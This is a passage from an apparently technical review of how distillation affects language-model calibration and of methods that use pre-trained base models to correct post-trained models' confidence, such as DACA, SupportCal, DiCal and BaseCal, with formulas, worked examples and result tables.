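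Much of that improvement didn't require an ensemble. When Kim and colleagues generated the extra text with one 300-million-parameter model, a new model of the same size reached a loss of about 3.43, the estimated limit for single models trained on the original text alone.

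## Distillation from a teacher of equal or larger size

Distilling an ensemble into one model, as Kim and colleagues did, is a special case of a more common method in which the student learns from a single teacher. Distillation can make the student better calibrated than ordinary training would, but it can also pass on the teacher's overconfidence.

### What the student learns from soft targets

An ordinary label names one right answer. A teacher supplies a soft target, a probability for every option. Let $q_k$ be the teacher's probability for option $k$, $p_k$ the student's, and $y$ the labelled answer. The usual loss mixes the two kinds of target:

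$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\bigl(-\log p_y\bigr) + \lambda\,\Bigl(-\sum_k q_k \log p_k\Bigr)$$

The first term is ordinary log loss, and the second is log loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. The developer chooses $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, to set the balance between them.

Suppose 70% of blurry photographs of a certain kind show dogs, 25% show wolves and 5% show foxes. One of these photographs is labeled "dog". The table gives the loss for three possible students, first with the label alone and then with each of two teachers ($\lambda = 1$).

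| Student's probabilities for dog, wolf and fox | Label "dog" | Calibrated teacher (70%, 25%, 5%) | Overconfident teacher (95%, 4%, 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 0.36 | **0.75** | 0.42 |
| 95%, 4%, 1% | 0.05 | 1.07 | **0.22** |
| 99.8%, 0.1%, 0.1% | **0.00** | 2.07 | 0.35 |

Training on the label alone pushes the student toward near-certainty. With the calibrated teacher, the student's loss is lowest at the true frequencies. With the overconfident teacher, it is lowest at 95%, which is 25 percentage points above the true frequency of 70%. Mixing in real labels helps only a little. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the teacher's probabilities, the best student over many such photographs gives dogs a probability of $0.7(1-\lambda) + 0.95\lambda$, which is still 92.5% when $\lambda$ is 0.9.

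A developer can also correct the teacher's overconfidence before distillation. Dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature of 2 turns its probabilities into about 76%, 16% and 8%, much closer to the truth. But the original 2015 recipe for distillation also divides the student's logits by that temperature during training, so the student learns the teacher's unsoftened logits and is just as overconfident once the temperature is removed.

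### Self-distillation, ensemble distillation and codistillation

In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same architecture and train on the same examples, yet the student often becomes more accurate than its teacher. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, attribute part of this gain to better label smoothing. Ordinary label smoothing lowers the correct class's target probability by the same amount for every image, whereas a teacher lowers it more for ambiguous images than for clear ones.

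To test the idea, they set the average target probability for the right label to about 85% in both self-distillation and label smoothing. On three image datasets, self-distillation was more accurate in every comparison and generally had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE). They believe their students were better calibrated because they softened only the teacher's probabilities.

"Beta smoothing" replaces the teacher with a running average of the network's own weights. The averaged network ranks the images in each batch by confidence, and the method smooths the labels of the least confident ones most. Its calibration compared well with that of self-distillation in most of the experiments, though its accuracy was usually lower. By the rules for counting compute, it takes about $8ND$, compared with $14ND$ for training a teacher, running it and training a student.

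Repeating self-distillation is also an inefficient use of compute. Zhang and Sabuncu trained ten generations of networks, each on the previous one's output, and accuracy and log loss generally improved. But a single student did better than all ten generations when they raised its teacher's temperature.

Reich, Mueller and Andrews (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, tested ensemble distillation on finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Most words are not names, so they measured ECE only on the most confident predictions for each type of name. In English, ECE was 5.5% for a single model, 3.0% for an ensemble of nine, and 3.3% for a student the size of one member. In German, the figures were 8.5%, 4.3% and 5.7%. The student kept about 90% of the ensemble's improvement in English and two thirds in German. They also found that temperature scaling added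 a separate benefit, so the ensemble's effect was not the same as that of a fitted temperature.

Those models were small. Distilling a language model from three full-size teachers would take $18ND$ to train the teachers, $6ND$ to run them and $6ND$ to train the student, or five times the compute of ordinary training.

Codistillation trains two copies of a network at the same time, without a separate teacher. Each copy's loss includes a term for matching the other's predictions. Rohan Anil and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 as a way to use more machines than one training run could use efficiently. If both copies read the same batches, each one's forward pass also supplies the other's targets, and training the pair takes about $12ND$ FLOPs.

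If the two copies train on the same examples, both can memorise the labels, and then neither corrects the other's overconfidence. Training them on different examples makes each copy's predictions on the other's data similar to AdaFlood's held-out predictions, although some information leaks between the copies because each learns from the other's predictions.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

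Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to nearly 700 results from distilling language models. In simplified form, the student's log loss is

$$L_S = L_T + g \left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $L_T$ is the teacher's log loss, $N_S$ the student's size and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are fitted constants, except for $g$, which grows as the teacher pulls ahead of the student. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's log loss.

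Improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse because $g$ grows, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. A small student can't reproduce the predictions of a much stronger teacher, so the best model available is not necessarily the best teacher for it.

Whether distillation beats ordinary training at equal total compute depends on what the developer has to pay for:

| Cost beyond the student's own training | Which gives the lower log loss |
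|---|---|
| None, because the teacher's outputs are already on disk | Distillation, until the budget is large enough for ordinary training to catch up |
| Running an existing teacher | Distillation, again up to a certain budget |
| Training the teacher, but not running it | Ordinary training |
| Training the teacher and running it for one student | Ordinary training |

The larger the student, the larger the training budget at which ordinary training matches distillation. When text is limited, a teacher's probabilities carry more information than the one token that came next. With enough text, the student can learn the token frequencies directly from it, and the teacher's errors become the main limitation.

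When many students share one teacher, each student's case is closer to the first two rows of the table. For a single student, a large budget is best used on a teacher that is only slightly larger than the student and trained on extra text, because a much larger teacher would add to the compute needed for every token the student reads.

The size of the possible saving is less clear. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distillation needs about three quarters of the usual compute for a student with 500 million parameters and half for one with 10 billion. They say these savings apply when the developer trains and runs the teacher for one student, but they also find that distillation never saves compute in that case. The estimates probably apply when the teacher already exists.

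### What the Apertus family cost

*LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026) reports compute figures for using one teacher to train several students. The teacher was Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model. The team ran it once over 1.7 trillion tokens of carefully filtered text and used its stored outputs to train three smaller models. The table compares their figures, in units of 10²² operations, with the $6ND$ and $2ND$ rules.

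| Step | Tokens | Reported operations | Operations by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training of the 8B teacher | 15 trillion | 37 | 73 |
| Producing the teacher's outputs | 1.7 trillion | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Training the 0.5B student | 1.7 trillion | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Training the 1.5B student | 1.7 trillion | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Training the 4B student | 1.7 trillion | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Every reported figure is about half of what the rules give, perhaps because Panferov and colleagues count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. This doesn't affect the ratios between steps. Their stated total for the family, 2.4 × 10²², also doesn't match the rows, which add up to 4.4 × 10²² excluding the teacher's original training. The higher figure is probably right, because it is 11.9% of the compute used to train the teacher, and they report a share of less than 12%.

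Producing the teacher's outputs would have added 70% to the training compute if only the 4B student had used them, and 700% if only the 0.5B student had. All three students shared the outputs, so producing them added 47% to the students' combined training compute. Training the 8B teacher only for these three students would have raised the total to about 14 times the compute used to train the students.

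The smallest student averaged 51.8% on six benchmarks, close to Qwen3-0.6B's 52.2%. By the same counting method, Qwen3-0.6B took 6.5 × 10²² operations to train, more than the whole distilled family took. The comparison covers accuracy, not calibration, and because the two models were trained on different text, it doesn't separate the teacher's benefit from the filtered data's.

### How truncated outputs change the student's probabilities

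Panferov and colleagues made two choices that affect calibration. They kept only the teacher's 256 largest probabilities for each token, to save space, and they gave the real text a weight of 10% in the loss.

Students that learn from the teacher's full output are usually well calibrated on next-token predictions. Busbridge and colleagues tested teachers of seven sizes, with ECEs between 0.4% and 0.6%. Students with 198 million parameters also had a low ECE, and more training text reduced it further. Ordinary pre-training had already calibrated the teachers, so distillation had little room to improve calibration.

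By contrast, students that learned only the teacher's most likely token became overconfident, and more text made their calibration worse. In the photograph example, a calibrated teacher's top answer is "dog" every time, so the student learns to predict "dog" with 100% confidence and is wrong 30% of the time.

Keeping the top 50 or 256 probabilities causes a milder form of the same error. In the earlier example, rescaling the stored probabilities raised the top token from 50% to 62.5%. Adding real text to the loss brings back some of the missing probability. With a weight of 30% on real text, and assuming the teacher is calibrated, the student's best probability for the top token is

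$$0.7 \times 62.5\% + 0.3 \times 50\% \approx 59\%.$$

The student is still overconfident, by nine points instead of 12.5. Log loss recovers much more, because giving the discarded tokens even a little probability avoids the largest penalties. When Busbridge and colleagues kept the top 128 entries, the student's log loss rose by 0.11 nats. With a 30% weight on real text, the student's log loss was within 0.01 nats of that with the full output. A developer who checks only log loss could therefore miss the remaining overconfidence.

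Random sampling, the remedy that Anshumann and colleagues proposed, avoids the bias. If token $k$ comes up $c_k$ times in $M$ draws, $c_k/M$ equals $q_k$ on average. The distillation loss is linear in the teacher's probabilities, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\sum_k \frac{c_k}{M}\log p_k\Bigr] = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k.$$

Targets sampled from the teacher's distribution are unbiased, even with one draw per position. Each target is noisy, but more draws reduce the noise, and it averages out over billions of tokens. Truncating the distribution instead causes an error that is always in the same direction, so more data cannot correct it.

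### On-policy distillation

In post-training, developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student generates responses and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes.

The usual loss for each token is the reverse KL divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$. It heavily penalises the student for favouring tokens that the teacher rates as very unlikely, but hardly penalises it for ignoring some of the teacher's plausible alternatives. A student that can't match the teacher exactly therefore tends to become too sharp. When Busbridge and colleagues tried this loss in pre-training, a student with 546 million parameters had a log loss of 2.70, compared with 2.42 under the standard distillation loss.

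A larger teacher does not ensure better feedback. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer the same questions many times, then compared the distillation loss for its right and wrong responses. On a difficult general-knowledge test, the loss favoured a wrong response on 60% of questions with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and on 66% with a 32-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, the figures were 35% to 39% for both teachers. Because the loss is summed over the whole response, it may favour short wrong answers over long correct ones. Still, the results give little reason to spend the extra compute on a teacher four times as large.

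Some newer methods don't need a larger teacher. A single model serves as both teacher and student, and only the teacher's prompt contains information beyond the question. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), this extra information is a worked answer from the training data. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), it is usually a successful response that the model has just produced.

### Why the student becomes too certain

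Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied how this difference in information affects stated confidence. They asked models to end each response with an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that it was correct. Suppose the student can solve a chemistry problem 40% of the time, and the teacher, which is given the solution, reports a confidence of 1.0. Because the student learns to match the teacher on every token, it also learns to write "1.0", but it won't have the solution when a user asks a similar question.

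In their theory, $\mu(x)$ is the student's chance of solving question $x$, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ is the teacher's chance when it also sees the extra information $z$. The student cannot work out $\mu_T(x,z)$ from the question alone. If $z$ came from an unselected sample, the student's best guess would be the average of $\mu_T(x,z)$ over all possible $z$, which equals $\mu(x)$. For example, if half of the hints raised the chance of success from 40% to 70% and the other half lowered it to 10%, the average would still be 40%.

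But developers choose hints that help, so the average target is too high:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \text{ helpful}}\bigl[\mu_T(x,z)\bigr] > \mu(x)$$

This inequality nearly restates the assumption that the hints help. The theory also shows that informative hints make the teacher's responses less varied on average, which pushes the student toward less varied responses too. Neither result predicts how overconfident a trained student will be.

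Distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although they say it makes overconfidence worse. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 31% of multiple-choice chemistry questions correctly with an average confidence of 90%. After SDFT it answered 49% correctly with a confidence of 97%, and after SDPO 81% with a confidence of 94%. Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more, so the gap shrank from 59 points to 48 with SDFT and 13 with SDPO. It also shrank in their tests on choosing and using software tools and in those with Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

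SDFT most clearly damaged Qwen3-8B's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On the tool-use questions, a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 40% of comparisons before training and 8.5% after. After training, nearly every answer had a confidence of 1.0, so most comparisons were ties.

### CaOPD: replacing the confidence target

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on how to answer but replaces its confidence with the student's measured success rate. For each question:

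1. The student writes eight responses without the extra information, and a program checks which are right. If five are, the success rate is 0.625.
2. The student writes another response that ends with a confidence. The developer overwrites that number with 0.625.
3. The developer makes the same replacement in the worked answer that the teacher sees, which would usually say 1.0.
4. The student trains on the edited response with the same loss as before.

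The confidence comes at the end of the response, so changing it barely affects the targets for the reasoning before it. At the end, the response and the teacher's prompt now both indicate a confidence of 0.625.

With only one response per question, the target is always 0 or 1, never an intermediate confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that using up to four responses left the model overconfident, while using more than eight added little. Even with eight, the measured accuracy on a question that the student gets right half the time has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

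CaOPD also sets the same target for every response to a question, correct or not, so it can teach a model which questions are hard but not which of its answers to the same question are wrong.

### Results on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B

The table compares each distillation method with and without CaOPD. The last column gives the Brier score of a forecast that always states the CaOPD model's overall accuracy.

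| Model and task | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | SDFT | 49.1% → 50.0% | 48.6% → 26.6% | 0.48 → 0.28 | 0.25 |
| | SDPO | 80.6% → 80.3% | 15.7% → 14.1% | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% → 70.6% | 32.1% → 22.8% | 0.32 → 0.24 | 0.21 |
| | SDPO | 66.2% → 70.9% | 29.8% → 13.3% | 0.30 → 0.16 | 0.21 |
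| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | SDFT | 45.2% → 44.8% | 42.9% → 17.6% | 0.42 → 0.26 | 0.25 |
| | SDPO | 63.0% → 64.0% | 28.6% → 24.1% | 0.28 → 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% → 72.1% | 30.4% → 17.7% | 0.30 → 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | SDPO | 68.0% → 67.6% | 31.4% → 18.0% | 0.31 → 0.20 | 0.22 |

CaOPD reduced ECE and the Brier score in all eight comparisons, with little or no loss of accuracy. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions, two reinforcement learning methods that reward calibration had about the same ECE as CaOPD with SDPO, but their accuracy was only 62% and 66%.

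The models were still far from calibrated. For Qwen3-8B on tool use with SDFT, average confidence after CaOPD was within one point of accuracy, but the ECE was 22.8% because overconfidence on some answers cancelled underconfidence on others in the average. In three of the four SDFT comparisons, the Brier score was worse than that of the constant forecast, which takes no training. With SDPO, CaOPD beat the constant forecast in every comparison, so its confidence carried useful information about individual questions.

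The tests were small. The SDFT accuracies are consistent with 210 chemistry questions and 68 tool-use questions. If those counts are right, a three-point gain on tool use is two more correct answers. Small tests also inflate ECE. Zhang and colleagues' main baselines don't include a simple correction fitted after training, although the checked responses that CaOPD uses would provide the labels needed to fit one.

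The learned confidence transferred only partly to new tasks. Qwen3-8B trained with CaOPD on tool use had an ECE of 36% on chemistry, compared with 60% after SDFT alone, but it was no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Training on chemistry barely helped on tool use, where the model's ECE was 31% with CaOPD and 33% without it, and its average confidence was 95%. A developer would probably need training questions from each kind of task.

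CaOPD can work without a program that checks answers. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues instead measured how often the student's responses agreed with one that the model wrote after seeing the extra information. For Qwen3-8B with SDFT, this substitution raised ECE only slightly, from 26.6% to 27.1% on chemistry and from 22.8% to 24.0% on tool use. The variant still needs a source of worked answers, and the agreement rate is only as reliable as those answers.

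### The added cost of CaOPD

SDPO already generates and checks several responses to each question, so CaOPD can reuse them with almost no extra computation. SDFT generates only one, so CaOPD adds eight. If all responses are equally long, SDFT takes about $10N$ operations per response token: $2N$ to generate the response, $2N$ to run the teacher and $6N$ to train the student. Generating eight more responses adds $16N$, for a total of $26N$, or 2.6 times as much. Zhang and colleagues report almost no increase in the time per training step, but they measured this with SDPO, where the responses were already available.

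Even the extra responses take little compute compared with pre-training. For a 70-billion-parameter model, generating eight 1,000-token responses to each of 100,000 questions takes about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.02% of the compute for pre-training on 20 tokens per parameter. The teacher is a running average of the student's weights, which takes at least 140 GB to store at that size, but SDFT and SDPO already keep this copy. CaOPD sets the confidence target without another model, and the trained student outputs its confidence in a single response.

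## Using the pre-trained model to calibrate its post-trained version

The developer of a post-trained model already has a second model of the same size, the base model, which is usually better calibrated. Using the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence adds only the compute and memory needed to run it.

### Calibration after each stage of post-training

The Allen Institute for AI has published versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages of post-training. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these versions on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.9% after tuning on example answers. It rose to 25.1% after direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, and was 25.2%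 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Three base models from other families or versions had ECEs between 4.4% and 9.5% on the same benchmark.

Calibration error also rises from stage to stage for free-text answers. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 16.3%, 19.6% and 21.2% for OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA after the same three stages. In both model families, preference tuning added more error than the reinforcement learning that followed it.

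### DACA: copying the base model's confidence

Luo and colleagues' method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), fits a temperature without labelled answers:

1. Collect questions from the task, without their answers.
2. Run the base model and the post-trained model on each question and store the probabilities they give to the options.
3. Drop every question on which the two models prefer different options.
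4. Find the one temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on the remaining questions.
5. Remove the base model and use the temperature on all future questions.

Let $A$ be the set of questions on which the models agree, $p_k$ the base model's probability for option $k$, and $q_k(T)$ the post-trained model's probability at temperature $T$. Step 4 minimises the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

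$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\sum_k p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{q_k(x;T)}$$

This is distillation from the base model with a single trainable number.

### Why disagreements push the temperature too high

Without step 3, the post-trained model would become underconfident. Suppose the base model is perfectly calibrated and the post-trained model copies its confidence exactly. The two models disagree on a fraction $\pi$ of the questions, and on those the base model's accuracy is $a_{\text{base}}$ and the post-trained model's is $a_{\text{post}}$. The first of Luo and colleagues' two propositions then amounts to

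$$\bigl|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr| = \pi\,\bigl|a_{\text{base}} - a_{\text{post}}\bigr|.$$

The copied confidence describes how often the base model is right, so it is too low for the post-trained model, which is right more often. Suppose the models disagree on 25% of questions, and the base model is right on 20% of those and the post-trained model on 60%. The copied confidence is then, on average, 10 percentage points below the post-trained model's accuracy, the same amount that post-training added to accuracy.

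The second proposition is about the temperature. Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and the post-trained model's logits for them are 6, 2, 0 and 0, which put almost all of the probability on A. The base model gives the same options probabilities of 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%, so its top answer is C.

| Temperature | Post-trained model's confidence in A | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
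| 1 | 97.7% | 3.93 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 1.62 |
| 4 | 55.1% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 36.1% | 0.43 |
| Infinite | 25.0% | 0.30 |

Changing the temperature cannot move the post-trained model's preference from A to C. Raising it only flattens the distribution, and on this question the divergence keeps falling until every option has a probability of 25%.

Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chosen option less than an even share, here 25%. That is too broad. *SupportCal* gives the exact condition, which is that the average of the post-trained model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their plain average. In the example, the weighted average is 1 and the plain average is 2. If the base model instead gave the options 20%, 70%, 5% and 5%, A would still have less than an even share, but the weighted average would be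 2.6. The best temperature would then be finite, at about 11, though it would still cut the confidence in A to 35%.

In a real fit, the condition applies to the average over all questions. The questions on which the two models agree usually keep the temperature finite, but those on which they disagree raise it. Dropping the disagreements prevents that increase.

DACA doesn't guarantee the right temperature, however, because agreement is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a calibrated base model has 60% confidence on a group of questions, and the post-trained model agrees with it on 70% of them. The base model might be right on 72% of the agreements and 32% of the disagreements, which averages to 60%. DACA would then fit the post-trained model's confidence to 60% on questions that it gets right 72% of the time. On the disagreements, which the fit ignores, the same temperature may leave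 it overconfident. The two errors can partly cancel, so tests are needed to show how well the method works.

### Results with the model's own base

The main test used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject and averaged the results. The last column gives the ECE with a temperature fitted to labelled answers.

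| Post-trained model | No correction | DACA | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels, and slightly better on three of the four models. This is probably because MMLU provides only a few labelled questions per subject for fitting, and a label carries less information than the base model's probabilities.

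Much of the remaining error may be noise. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, or about 250 per subject. With so few questions split into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of roughly five percentage points. On MedMCQA, where all the questions form one test, DACA reduced the ECE of Llama 3 70B from 19.8% to 3.5%, compared with 3.6% for temperature scaling with labels.

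DACA also corrected most of the miscalibration from each stage of post-training. The three versions of Llama 3.1 8B ended with ECEs of 4.6%, 5.4% and 6.0%, and their Brier scores fell from between 0.24 and 0.28 to about 0.21. So preference tuning seems to have inflated the model's confidence, which a single temperature can correct, without destroying much of the information in its probabilities.

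Another group's tests support these results, with some exceptions. In *SupportCal*, DACA lowered the average ECE of 12 models on MedMCQA from 31.9% to 6.7%, and that of seven models on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, from 26.4% to 7.8%. But Yi 1.5 9B still had an ECE of 19.8% on MathQA with DACA. Averaging the model's predictions over different orders of the answer options, which needs several runs per question but no second model, gave a slightly lower average ECE on MathQA, 7.5%.

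### Small base models for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3

A post-trained model can be calibrated using a base model other than its own. OpenAI has never released a base version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues calibrated it on MedMCQA with three small open base models.

| Base model used | Its own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE | GPT-4o's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.2% | 0.216 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 8.0% | 0.150 |
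| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 7.8% | 0.150 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.4% | 7.0% | 0.148 |

Using any of the three base models removed more than 60% of the calibration error. The best-calibrated one gave the best result, but it was also the largest, and the three results differed by only one percentage point. Results were similar for DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, whose ECE fell from 20.5% to 7.1% with Llama 3 8B and to 6.7% with Gemma 3 12B. At 16 bits, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 1.3 TB and Llama 3 8B's take up 16 GB, about 1% as much.

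DACA therefore did not need a peer model here. A small base model has less knowledge than GPT-4o, but DACA only needs it to give reasonable probabilities on questions where the two models agree. The fit combines these probabilities into one number, so errors on individual questions have little effect unless they are all in the same direction.

A base model as strong as GPT-4o might have calibrated it better. Its ECEs of 7% to 8% are about twice those of Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which were calibrated with their own base models on the same benchmark. But the models differ in other ways, and Luo and colleagues don't report results for GPT-4o with a temperature fitted to labelled data, so the effect of using a weaker base model is unknown.

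The second model runs only while the developer fits the temperature. For 1,000 questions of 200 tokens each, an 8-billion-parameter base model needs about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or eight seconds on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. A 70-billion-parameter model would need just over a minute. The two models don't have to be in memory together, because the fit uses only a few stored probabilities per question.

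### Limits of a single temperature

DACA needs a fixed list of options that both models can choose from. To use it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Luo and colleagues had each post-trained model write an answer, then asked both that model and its pre-trained version whether the answer was correct, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. DACA reduced the ECE of all six models tested, in the best case from 31.0% to 5.2%. But their Brier scores afterwards ranged from 0.252 to 0.331, all worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always stating 50%.

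One temperature per task also can't raise confidence on some questions and lower it on others according to how likely the model is to be right. A temperature fitted to one task may not suit another, a problem that CALM's developers also found with labelled temperature scaling. A developer can easily refit DACA for each task if the questions come in recognisable groups.

### Putting the disagreements back

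Dropping the questions on which the two models disagree can discard much of the data. In *SupportCal*'s tests, a model and its own base disagreed on a median of 29% of questions in MedMCQA and 47% in MathQA. Adding a random subset of these questions back to the fit improved calibration, and adding 40% to 60% of them worked best. Adding all of them made calibration worse again.

*SupportCal* keeps every question but weights each disagreement by the product of two factors. The first is the base model's probability for the post-trained model's choice, divided by its probability for its own top choice. If those are 40% and 50%, the factor is 0.8. The second is the average of the same ratio over one to four other base models of similar size. If that is 0.7, the question counts 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 times as much as an agreement. Sharp contradictions, which push the temperature towards infinity, therefore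 count for little.

The weights lowered the average ECE from 6.7% to 5.1% on MedMCQA and from 7.8% to 5.7% on MathQA. The other base models matter, because in several cases the first factor alone did worse than dropping the disagreements. To choose the best combination, the developer has to run all the candidates, up to eight more models, on the unlabelled questions. This takes minutes, only has to be done once, and lowers the ECE by one or two percentage points.

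DiCal, which first appeared in January 2026 as Dual-Align, uses the two models' internal states instead. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied each model's output layer to the hidden state after every layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. When the models agreed on a question, their intermediate answers stayed close throughout. When they disagreed, their intermediate answers were similar in the early layers and then diverged sharply at one layer.

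From that layer on, DiCal takes the logit of the model's answer at each layer and turns these logits into weights with a softmax. It then calculates the entropy of the weights. Low entropy means one layer has most of the weight. Suppose the logits at the last three layers are 2, 6 and 10. The entropy is 0.09, out of a maximum of 1.10. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 raises it to 0.83. If the base model's entropy on the same question is 0.83, DiCal's second loss, the squared difference between the two entropies, is lowest at a temperature of 4.

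The full loss for a question mixes the two aims:

$$(1-\Delta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{confidence}} + \Delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{process}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{confidence}}$ is DACA's KL divergence, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{process}}$ is the squared difference in entropy, and $\Delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the models disagree. A strong disagreement therefore pulls the temperature mostly towards a finite target. The result is again a single temperature.

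| Post-trained model, MMLU | No correction | DACA | DiCal | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

DiCal came close to the temperature fitted with labels on all three models. Its advantage over DACA was much smaller on two other sizes of Qwen2.5. On the 7B model, DiCal had an ECE of 9.4% and DACA had 10.3%. On the 32B model, DiCal had 9.2% and DACA had 11.0%.

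It is less clear why DiCal works, because the entropy across layers doesn't measure how often an answer is right. Luo and colleagues prove that the difference in entropy limits the calibration error, but only up to a constant that depends on the base model and may be large. DiCal also lacks DACA's main saving, because it can't use a small open model to calibrate GPT-4o. It compares the two models layer by layer, so it needs the weights of both and, in practice, a base model with the same architecture.

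### BaseCal: confidence for each answer

BaseCal drops the temperature and takes the confidence for each answer from the base model. In the simpler version, re-evaluation, the post-trained model writes an answer of $n$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_n$, to a question $x$. The base model reads the question and the answer, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens:

$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

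For a multiple-choice answer of one letter, the average token probability is the base model's probability for that option. For longer answers, it is only a rough guide to the probability of the whole answer. If the base model gives "Neil" a probability of 30% and then gives "Armstrong" 98%, the average is 64%, but the probability of the full name is only 29%.

Re-evaluation requires the whole base model at every query. The second version, projection, avoids this by training a small add-on:

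1. The post-trained model answers up to 10,000 questions, for which nobody needs to know the right answers.
2. Both models read the questions and answers, and the developer stores their final hidden states for each token.
3. The developer trains one linear layer to turn the post-trained model's hidden states into the base model's.
4. At each query, the new layer converts the hidden states that the post-trained model has already computed, and the base model's output layer turns the results into probabilities.

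In a network with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the linear layer has 17 million weights and the output layer has 524 million. At 16 bits per weight, the two layers take up about 1.1 GB, compared with 16 GB for a full 8-billion-parameter model. They need about 7% as much compute per token as the full model.

Tan and colleagues tested both versions on five sets of questions. The table shows the ECE on three of them. Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google's search engine.

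| Model | Questions | No correction | DACA | Projection | Re-evaluation | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 17.3% | – | 3.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| | Natural Questions | 45.3% | – | 24.9% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| | MMLU | 10.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 34.1% | – | 13.9% | 11.2% | 9.0% |
| | Natural Questions | 55.6% | – | 33.8% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
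| | MMLU | 25.7% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 3.9% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 21.2% | – | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| | Natural Questions | 44.0% | – | 27.1% | 23.0% | 7.4% |
| | MMLU | 24.7% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 17.1% |

Averaged over all 15 combinations of model and question set, the ECE was 37.0% without correction, 18.6% with projection and 16.4% with re-evaluation. Projection achieved about 90% of the improvement from re-evaluation and took a small fraction of the computation to run. It also worked on larger models. For Qwen2.5 72B on TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 20.9% to 5.0% with projection and 4.4% with re-evaluation.

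The results on Natural Questions are much weaker. The ECE is 25%, so the confidence is still badly wrong, and a temperature fitted on labelled data did far better. Averaging over tokens may be part of the reason, since the later words of a wrong name are easy to predict. The labelled temperature probably did poorly on MMLU because the questions used to fit it seem to have differed from the test questions.

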